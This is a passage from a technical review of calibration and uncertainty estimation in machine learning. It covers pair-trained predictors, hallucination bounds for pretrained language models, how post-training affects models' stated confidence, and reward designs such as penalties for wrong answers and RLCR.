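| Twenty simulations with several features | 0.523–0.851 | 0.928–0.998 |
| Nine simulated treatment effects | 0.729–0.968 | 0.968–1.000 |
| Seven real tasks | 0.614–0.842 | 0.966–1.000 |

More data alone did not fix the intervals without a cushion. In one linear simulation, their coverage was still 0.845 with 3,000 rows. These results also help explain the poor coverage of Nagler and Rügamer's bootstrap. Shi and colleagues found that the bootstrap overstated the variation between samples, by a factor of 1.64 in variance on the sine curve, so when its intervals still miss the truth, the cause is probably bias.

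The cushion is crude, and TabCUQ's intervals were typically about twice as wide as those of a benchmark that knew the true bias and variance. Coverage near 100% at a stated 95% is a form of underconfidence. Because r is a maximum, it also grows with the number of repetitions, by 8.5% to 14.4% when repetitions increase from 100 to 500. The proof of coverage applies to kernel regression, a simple weighted average of nearby outcomes, and Shi and colleagues say it does not extend to pretrained networks. On the real tasks, another model fitted to a much larger sample stood in for the truth.

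### Training on pairs of answers

A PFN learns about repeated flips because its training data contain many observations from each task. An ordinary classifier is usually trained on one label per input, so it can't learn to tell a fair coin from an unfamiliar one. To fix this, *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposed collecting two independent labels for each input and training the network to predict the pair.

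Suppose half the coins in a collection have a bias of 0.2 and half have 0.8, and the network cannot tell them apart. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip. If it is then shown that the first flip landed heads, it should raise its forecast for the second to 0.68. If all the coins were fair, the forecast should stay at 0.5. The paper compares using the first flip in this way to a student copying a neighbour's answer only when he does not know his own. The variance formula from the two-flip example gives 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09, a standard deviation of 0.3, exactly the distance of each coin's bias from 0.5.

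Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues prove that this works in general. They call a predictor second-order calibrated if its outputs give both the average of the true probabilities and how much they vary among inputs it cannot distinguish. This holds exactly when the predictor is calibrated in the ordinary sense on pairs. Log loss on pairs is a proper scoring rule, so standard training moves the predictor towards calibration on pairs.

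The measure also detects errors that all the networks in an ensemble share. In a demonstration with plentiful data, an ensemble and a Gaussian process gave low uncertainty estimates despite fitting poorly, while the pair-trained network's estimate matched its error. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small images that many people have labelled, the pair-trained network's variance estimates were better calibrated than those of several existing methods. In artificial language and navigation tasks, the same approach detected false statements and unsafe actions, although the training data contained no examples of either.

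The two answers must be independent draws from the process that the user cares about. If two human labellers share a misconception, they will agree, and the network will correctly show no lack of knowledge about what labellers say, though it may still be wrong about the image.

### Is there anything to check against?

Jessica raises a more basic objection in her post on Gelman's blog. We can compare a forecast of rain with the weather, but no one observes the true probability of rain, let alone a distribution over it. She cites work by Viktor Bengs and colleagues showing that no loss function rewards a predictor for reporting its actual second-order uncertainty in the way that a proper scoring rule rewards it for reporting its actual probabilities. Some losses that researchers have proposed for this purpose reward a predictor for appearing certain.

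Pairs of flips answer part of this objection, because two heads in a row is an observable event. If a predictor assigns this event a probability of 1/3 for many coins, someone can flip each coin twice and count how often both flips land heads. In a reply to the post, a researcher makes a similar argument for any setting with several independent labels per item, and says that calibration against those labels is both necessary and sufficient for a good split between the two kinds of uncertainty. Each additional label tests more of the distribution. For example, the uniform prior and the prior on 0.21 and 0.79 would pass the same tests until someone flipped each coin four times.

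Many events happen only once, such as a patient's outcome or whether a bank fails next year. For these, a martingale posterior gives the epistemic uncertainty implied by the predictor's forecasts, but observing the outcome cannot confirm it. The split between lack of knowledge and chance also depends on what counts as a repeat. In tabular data, a repeat is another row with the same features, so the effects of anything the columns leave out count as chance. If a hospital adds a genetic test to its records, some of what looked like chance becomes learnable.

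## Language models pretrained to predict text

A language model is trained on documents that people have written rather than on data from a simulator, so its prior is whatever mixture of subjects, authors and opinions those documents contain. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each position in a document. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss on the token that follows. A base model is a network that has had only this stage of training.

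### The ideal text predictor

Let p(x) be the frequency of document x in the source of the text, and p̂(x) the probability that the model assigns to it. The model's probabilities for successive tokens multiply to p̂(x), so its token losses add up to −log p̂(x), and minimising their total is maximum likelihood. As with simulated datasets, the average loss exceeds the entropy of the source by KL(p ‖ p̂), so the ideal predictor has p̂ = p. After any opening passage, it assigns each next token a probability equal to that token's frequency among source documents that begin with the passage.

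An opening passage usually doesn't settle who is writing or what she will claim. The ideal predictor averages over these possibilities, weighting each by how often it leads to such an opening. Its output is therefore a posterior predictive distribution, like the forecast of 0.8 after three heads, with the text source in place of the mint. Real networks only approximate this distribution, because few long passages occur more than once and the network has to generalise from similar ones.

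A program can also use the model to generate text, by repeatedly drawing a token at random from the model's distribution for the next token and appending it to the passage. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, stress that prediction and generation have different aims. After "Alexa had a tuna", a good predictor gives "sandwich" a high probability. But a generator that completes such sentences at random will mostly produce false statements about what people ate.

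### A false claim in nine documents out of ten

Suppose nine in ten documents that discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon falsely claim that it is. At the point where a document affirms or denies the claim, the ideal predictor gives "visible" a probability of 0.9. This is perfectly calibrated for the text but badly wrong as a probability that the wall is visible, and more documents from the same source would not change it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) lists errors copied from training data among the reasons base models produce falsehoods.

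Calibration concerns groups of claims, so one misconception does not make a predictor miscalibrated about the truth. On 1,000 questions where nine in ten documents give the same answer, the ideal predictor assigns that answer a probability of 0.9. If the majority is right on 900 questions, the predictor is calibrated about the truth as well as the text. If the majority is right on 980, the predictor is underconfident. If someone chose the questions because most writers get them wrong, the predictor is severely overconfident. Minimizing log loss leads to the 0.9 prediction, but how often the majority is right depends on the writers and the choice of questions.

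The prediction also depends on the opening passage. If it reads like an astronomy textbook, the relevant documents are mostly by writers who checked the claim, so the probability of "visible" falls. A well-chosen prompt can therefore bring the model's probabilities closer to the truth, but they still reflect how often writers make a claim. The proposed Scientist AI Predictor is meant to predict whether a claim is true separately from whether someone states it.

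### Why low loss tends to bring calibration

A network can be calibrated without reaching the ideal. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when its expected loss under a strictly proper scoring rule can't be lowered by replacing each output with a function of that output alone.

Suppose a predictor gives probability 0.7 to many claims, of which 60% are true. Its average log loss on them is 0.696. Replacing 0.7 with 0.6 wherever it occurs reduces the loss to 0.673. If 70% of the claims were true instead, replacing 0.7 with any other single number would raise the loss.

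Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version, which allows only corrections that vary gradually with the predictor's output v. It measures miscalibration by smooth calibration error, the largest correlation between the predictor's errors and any bounded, gradually varying function of its outputs. For squared loss, the square of the smooth calibration error is at most the amount by which a gradual correction can reduce the loss. If no such correction can reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

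Whether training removes these easy improvements depends on three conditions:

- The network must be able to represent the corrected predictor. Deep networks usually can, since a few extra layers are enough to compute a simple function of the output.
- Training must find the correction. Błasiok and colleagues consider this plausible for well-trained networks, but it is a heuristic assumption.
- The loss must be low on new data from the same source, because a network can fit its training examples perfectly and still be overconfident on others.

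Logistic regression can fail the first condition. In one of the paper's examples, half the items have label 0, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half have label 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The two labels are equally common between −1 and 1, so the correct probability of label 1 there is 0.5. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and even with unlimited data, the curve with the lowest log loss gives label 1 a probability of about 0.80 at x = 0.95.

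An earlier generation of image classifiers failed the third condition, because developers trained them on small datasets until the classifiers fitted the training labels almost perfectly. Many large language models see each document only once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text. Developers also monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises.

By this argument, maximum likelihood training can produce calibrated predictions without an explicit prior or averaging over network weights. The argument applies only to text like the training text, and only to the event that the loss scores.

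### From tokens to answers

A model's token predictions can be calibrated even if the model is useless as a source of facts. Kalai and Vempala mention trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated at the level of words but produce mostly gibberish.

Early tests of calibration about facts used questions with single-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. They extended this to open questions by having a model propose an answer and then give the probability that the answer was true. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds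 of task.

An open question allows many wordings of the same answer, and the probability of any one wording says little about the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by sampling:

1. Give the model a question, preceded by five worked examples in the desired style.
2. Sample 50 responses, drawing each token from the model's own unaltered probabilities.
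3. Group responses that give the same answer, by matching text or with the help of another language model.
4. Take the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence, and check whether that answer is correct.

For example, if 35 of the 50 responses are "Canberra", the confidence is 0.7. The model is calibrated if the most common answer is correct on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7.

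The researchers ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They used two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as far larger ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak model can therefore be calibrated by having low confidence on the many questions it gets wrong. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions found that calibration improves with size, so the effect of size may depend on how researchers measure confidence. Post-trained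 models were often overconfident.

These results concern whether answers are true, although training rewards only predicting text. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation applies only if the test questions and their correct answers resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. Quiz questions in print usually come with correct answers, and the five worked examples probably steer the model towards that kind of text. TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, does not meet this condition. The researchers did not test it, but they say miscalibration there would be consistent with their theory.

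### Predicting the answer before the first word

Base models are not trained to state their confidence in an answer, so it is not obvious why that confidence should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about easy improvements from single outputs to whole responses. Suppose a model's most common answer is correct only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence in that answer is 0.7. Its loss would fall if it gave less probability to every response containing that answer.

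The difficulty is that a language model can make this change only one token at a time. To lower the total probability of an answer, it has to adjust each token according to how likely that token is to lead there. Let g be the chance that a response which begins with a given token will end with the most common answer. To reduce the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6, the model multiplies the token's probability by 1 − g + 0.643g, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For a question about the capital of Australia, the first token might change as follows:

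| First token | Original probability | Chance of answering "Canberra" | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "It" | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

The probability of "It" stays the same because responses that begin with "It" give both answers in the original proportions. The correction for those responses comes later, when the model names the city.

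The adjustment is simple for a network that can compute g at each step. This includes predicting its own distribution of answers before it writes anything, but the network does not need to know which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated about answers exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss, and that a small circuit can make the adjustment if it is given the values of g. Like Błasiok and colleagues, they assume rather than prove that training finds every adjustment that is easy to learn.

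Written reasoning should break this mechanism, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Base models that reasoned before answering were indeed poorly calibrated and underconfident on the maths problems. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct but often had only a modest lead. For example, if 30 of 50 responses give the same answer, the model's confidence in that answer is 0.6, which is far too low when such answers are nearly always right.

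The researchers also tested the mechanism directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict the model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. This training requires no correct answers. On GSM8K, the models that learned to predict their answer distributions more accurately were also better calibrated. The evidence is a correlation within one model family on one dataset, but it supports the theory's main prediction.

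Measuring confidence this way takes many responses per question, which requires a lot of computation in ordinary use. It also assumes that two answers are either the same or different. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a model that is certain of an answer but supports it with different facts each time. A strict comparison of meanings would treat these responses as disagreeing. The paper proposes scoring how well one response matches another for the user's purpose. The model is calibrated if its expected score, computed from its own samples, equals its average score against real reference answers.

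### Facts that appear only once

Nakkiran and colleagues measure a model's confidence in its most common answer, but a model that generates text by sampling does not always give that answer. Suppose it assigns calibrated probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two answers. A sampled answer is then correct with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. With many possible answers, a sampled answer may almost always be wrong.

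A birthday that appears nowhere in the training text is an extreme case. Ignoring leap years, the best a predictor can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since each date is correct for about one person in 365, but a date sampled from them is wrong 364 times in 365. The generated sentence states the date as plainly as any other fact, without giving its probability. Repeated sampling would reveal the uncertainty, because the dates would vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has had post-training, for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different wrong dates.

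Kalai and Vempala turn this example into a lower bound on hallucination, the generation of plausible falsehoods. They assume a training set of n error-free documents, each stating at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, so no rule can predict those missing from the training set.

First, the share of training documents whose fact appears only once can be used to estimate how often further documents will state new facts. If fact i has frequency pᵢ in the text source, the expected share of the n training documents whose fact appears exactly once is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected probability that the next document states a fact absent from training is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. These are almost equal for large n, so if 20% of the training documents state a fact found in no other, about 20% of further documents will state new facts. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which originated with Alan Turing.

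Second, a calibrated generator must assign new statements roughly the same total probability as they have in the text. Kalai and Vempala call a generator calibrated if the statements it generates with probability z each have an average frequency of z in the text source. Under their assumptions, a generator that only repeated training facts would not be calibrated, because new facts keep appearing in real text.

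Third, the generator cannot distinguish true new statements from false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

With probability at least 1 − ε, their simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ m − c − 3r/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε) / n)

where m is the share of facts that appear once, c is the generator's miscalibration, and r is the maximum ratio of true to false statements. With a million documents and ε = 0.01, the last term is only 0.006. For birthdays, however, r is 1/364 and the third term is 0.82, so the bound is useless at that level of certainty. It works better for something like lunches, where the possible combinations of person, food, place and date vastly outnumber the true ones.

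Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for questions with a fixed set of possible answers, where "I don't know" is also an allowed response. Suppose a model trains on a billion questions about birthdays, and 20% of these examples give the birthday of someone whose birthday appears only once. With probability at least 99%, any model with no miscalibration of the relevant kind gives false answers to at least 18.9% of questions from the same source. They also prove that an efficient calibrated algorithm can keep the rate of false answers below 20.0%, so the lower bound is nearly as high as it could be.

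### From classifying statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers errors of any kind, including those that have nothing to do with rare facts. They compare generation with a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are valid statements drawn from the text source, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly from the set of plausible ones. Any language model can act as the classifier. It accepts a statement if its probability exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem states that

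generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of accepted statements under the model and under the text source.

The proof splits twice the classification error into two parts, the share of errors accepted and the share of valid text rejected. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The share of valid text rejected is at most δ plus the model's total probability for rejected statements. That total comes from rejected errors, whose probability counts towards the generation error, and from at most V valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/E. Adding these bounds gives the theorem.

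Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gives accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up to correct this reduces its log loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the magnitude of the slope of the loss with respect to this scaling. Such rescaling is the same kind of easy improvement that Błasiok and colleagues describe, though δ tests calibration at only one threshold.

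The theorem starts from classification error, so it also applies to models that are too simple for their task. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same phrase beginning with "He". If the two openings are equally common and the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", the model gets at least half of the completions wrong, however often both sentences appear in training.

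### When the bounds apply

Assuming error-free training data makes the results stronger, because false claims in the data would normally add to the errors. The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more restrictive. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from examples, so the argument about rare facts gives no reason to expect errors there. Many other facts are partly predictable, such as what someone who eats the same lunch every day ate on a day that no document describes. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that error rates might be lower for real text than in their model, for instance because documents contain several related facts.

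The argument also does not explain false statements about facts that appear many times in the training data. Most published articles are listed in several places, so few references should appear only once, yet language models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be responsible, since a network must also store many other facts.

The bound for birthdays applies to the average error rate over questions, weighted by how often each occurs in the text source. Users will see fewer errors than this average when they ask about Einstein and more when they ask about private individuals.

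The least certain premise is that real base models are calibrated in the required sense. Kalai and Vempala say their measure is computationally intractable for many models. Nakkiran and colleagues' results make the premise more plausible, but those results concern the most common answer to a question, not the total probability of unfamiliar statements. The argument from easy improvements directly supports a small δ if pretraining finds the scaling.

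A calibrated generator cannot rely on "I don't know" to avoid false statements. A base model learns to produce this phrase as often as writers do in similar passages, but writers mostly choose subjects they know something about. Obituary writers, for example, almost never say that they don't know the date of birth. How often writers admit ignorance is therefore a poor guide to how often the model should.

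A system can avoid false statements by giving up calibration as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Much of post-training is meant to make models more like this system.

The lower bounds hold for any learning algorithm, so they would still apply if exact Bayesian inference replaced maximum likelihood. When a person's birthday is missing from the data, the exact posterior predictive distribution also gives each date a probability of 1/365, and a date sampled from it is just as likely to be false. To avoid giving a false date, a Bayesian predictor would have to report the probability or decline to answer, and a network trained by maximum likelihood could do the same if its probabilities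 were calibrated.

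## What post-training does to stated confidence

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, the kind of model most people use. Instruction tuning still minimises log loss, now on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning instead gives each whole answer a score, called the reward, and adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward. Minimising log loss tends to make base models calibrated, so changing the objective can undo that calibration.

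### Token probabilities, stated confidence and abstention

A model answering a multiple-choice question can signal its confidence through the probability it gives the answer's token, the confidence it states in writing, and whether it declines to answer. These signals may not match. For example, a model can give the letter B a token probability of 0.7, write that it is 95% sure, and never decline to answer.

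Token probabilities and stated percentages both give a numerical confidence for each answer, so researchers can compute log loss or expected calibration error from either. Many prefer the Brier score, the average of (q − a)², where q is the confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a proper scoring rule and, unlike log loss, never exceeds 1.

Confidence stated in words, such as "high", has no agreed numerical value, so researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so a model that gives 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one gets a perfect score of 1.

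A model that abstains doesn't state a confidence. Researchers evaluate abstention either by reporting how often the model answers and how many of those answers are right, or by assigning points to right, wrong and missing answers.

### Before and after post-training

The best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training is of an older model, GPT-4. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI (2023) plotted the model's token probabilities for the options A to D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The plots cover only token probabilities, so they don't show how well GPT-4 could state its confidence.

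Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to separate the effects of two post-training steps. The base model and an instruction-tuned version were better calibrated than a third version also trained with direct preference optimisation. This method trains the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable, using a loss that is not a proper scoring rule. The other two versions were trained only on log loss, which is a proper scoring rule.

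A pretrained model can help correct the miscalibration that post-training causes. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model, Gemma-3-12B, as a reference for correcting GPT-4o's confidence, which reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21% to 7%.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports opposite results for Qwen3. Across model sizes, the post-trained versions had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than the base versions with all three methods used to estimate uncertainty. The effect of post-training depends on which procedure a developer uses and which signal a researcher measures.

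### Stated confidence in 2026

Recent models vary widely. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, mathematics, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Each model chose one of four options and stated the probability that its choice was right. Guessing at random and claiming 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875.

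Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than calibrated guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, the same as a model that always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time. Its stated probabilities clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

The Brier score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, so the near-tie between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the human volunteer is misleading. Gemini answered 82.7% of questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Varying its confidence lowered its score by only 0.040 (lower is better). The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 with constant confidence, but varying it lowered the score by 0.103. The volunteer was much better at telling right answers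 from wrong ones, although one person is a small sample.

Not every model was overconfident; Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. How refusals are scored also matters, because some models often declined to reproduce copyrighted text. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so a model could not improve its score by skipping hard questions.

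In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models. On simple questions about charts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time, with average stated confidence of 97.9% and 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8%, but it was right only 84.3% of the time. In a harder test, the models had to find answers in a folder of financial documents padded with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell to between 67.5% and 80.5%, and Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The harder test had only 41 invented questions, and an audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how its grading program judged answers.

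A model can state a poorly calibrated percentage even when it has better information internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' internal activity that gives a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, and found that stated confidence follows a separate, nearly perpendicular direction. Adjusting the activity so that stated confidence matches the internal estimate substantially reduced calibration error.

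### Why rewards favour confident answers

Suppose a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. In the earlier example of two answers with calibrated probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, sampling scores 0.58 on average, but always giving the likelier answer scores 0.7. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes that answer's token probability towards 1, although it is right only 70% of the time, so training can improve accuracy while making the token probabilities less calibrated.

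Right-or-wrong grading also discourages abstention. "I don't know" earns nothing, while a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit. They do not measure how strongly these benchmarks shape training, so this part of their argument rests on the incentive.

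If the grader checks only the answer, claiming 60% confidence earns the same score as claiming 100%, so the reward does nothing to make the stated number accurate. Human preferences may push stated confidence upwards. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer answers with fewer signs of doubt.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, give 1 point for a right one and 0 for "I don't know", and state the threshold t in the instructions. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

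p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence p exceeds the threshold t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score, p = 0.6 | Expected score, p = 0.8 | Expected score, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
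| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. For t = 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

Without a stated threshold, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the hidden penalty. When the instructions state the confidence threshold t, a single model can score best at every setting by abstaining whenever its confidence is below t. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by varying t and comparing error rates, without asking the model for a percentage.

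### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the confidence itself into the reward. Their method, RLCR, has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence q. With a = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (q − a)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

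Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier term. With log loss, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 when the model states 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers to hard questions. The Brier term avoids this problem because its penalty is bounded.

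The RLCR reward is twice the threshold rule's score, rescaled and averaged over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. The rescaling multiplies the points by 1 − t, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. This doesn't change when answering has a positive expected score. A model that answers whenever q exceeds t then averages q − q²/2 if its answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. The corresponding RLCR rewards are 2q − q² and −q².

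Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to vary how much relevant information the model received. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards, and with a second network trained to evaluate the ordinary model's answers. The last two columns show averages over six datasets not used in training.

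| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary, plus judging network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's calibration error and Brier score on HotpotQA were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. These are the values it would get by stating 100% confidence on every question. RLCR removed nearly all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point.

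Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the written analysis still reached 0.09.

RLCR was much less reliable on unfamiliar datasets. Its error there was 0.21, about half the base model's but still too high for a user to take the stated percentages literally. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere.

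The base model's error of 0.53 also helps explain why studies of post-training disagree. Base models from the same family were well calibrated when Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by repeated sampling. A base model has had little training to state a percentage when asked, so post-training can improve the calibration of its stated confidence while making its token probabilities less well calibrated.

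### Teaching a model how often it is right

Uncertainty distillation, the method of Hager and colleagues, uses the spread of a model's own answers:

1. Sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions with known answers, and count how often the model gives each one.
2. Fit a rising step function that converts these frequencies into the observed share of right answers.
3. Divide the resulting probabilities into five levels, from "very low" to "very high" confidence.
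4. Fine-tune the model on its own answers, each followed by the appropriate label.

The finished model needs to generate only one answer to express its confidence. The next table compares it with the same model simply prompted to state a confidence. SocialIQA contains questions about social situations.

| Model and test | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, distilled | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, distilled |
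|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |

Before distillation, Llama-3B's confidence labels on SocialIQA were useless, since 68.4% of its answers were right at the lowest confidence level and 65.1% at the highest. Distillation fixed this, but it sometimes reduced accuracy considerably. Llama-3B, for example, lost eight points on MMLU.

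The method works best with questions that the model has not seen before. When a model had already trained on the calibration questions, a simpler score based on token probabilities did slightly better than the method, with an AUROC of 0.892 against 0.873. Hager and colleagues did not test whether the labels stay accurate on new kinds of question, or try models with more than 8 billion parameters. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its planned experiment on Gemma 3 4B gave a negative result, and that the approach worked only after later changes.

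### Forecasting real events

No model can have memorised the answers to questions about future events. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, leave the forecasting model unchanged and train a separate calibrator, a language model with 1 billion parameters. The calibrator takes the question and the first model's stated forecast, then outputs a mixture of five Beta distributions over the event's probability. The mixture's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

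The loss has two parts. The first is log loss on the outcome, computed from the mean of the predicted distribution. This cannot determine the variance, since Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 0.6 and therefore the same loss. The second part pulls the predicted distribution towards a histogram of human forecasts. On Metaculus, where users submit probabilities, the histogram shows how much people disagree. Polymarket, a betting market, provides only prices, so its histogram shows how much the price moved over time.

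The researchers collected 11,355 questions from the two platforms. They trained on questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. They also tested the calibrator, without retraining it, on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another market. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B's forecasts. Platt scaling and isotonic regression are standard corrections that adjust a given stated probability the same way for every question.

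| Forecast | Brier, original platforms | Calibration error, original platforms | Brier, Kalshi | Calibration error, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

The standard corrections made the Kalshi forecasts worse, while the new calibrator still improved them. The absolute improvement was modest, and the calibrator's Brier score of 0.228 was only slightly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

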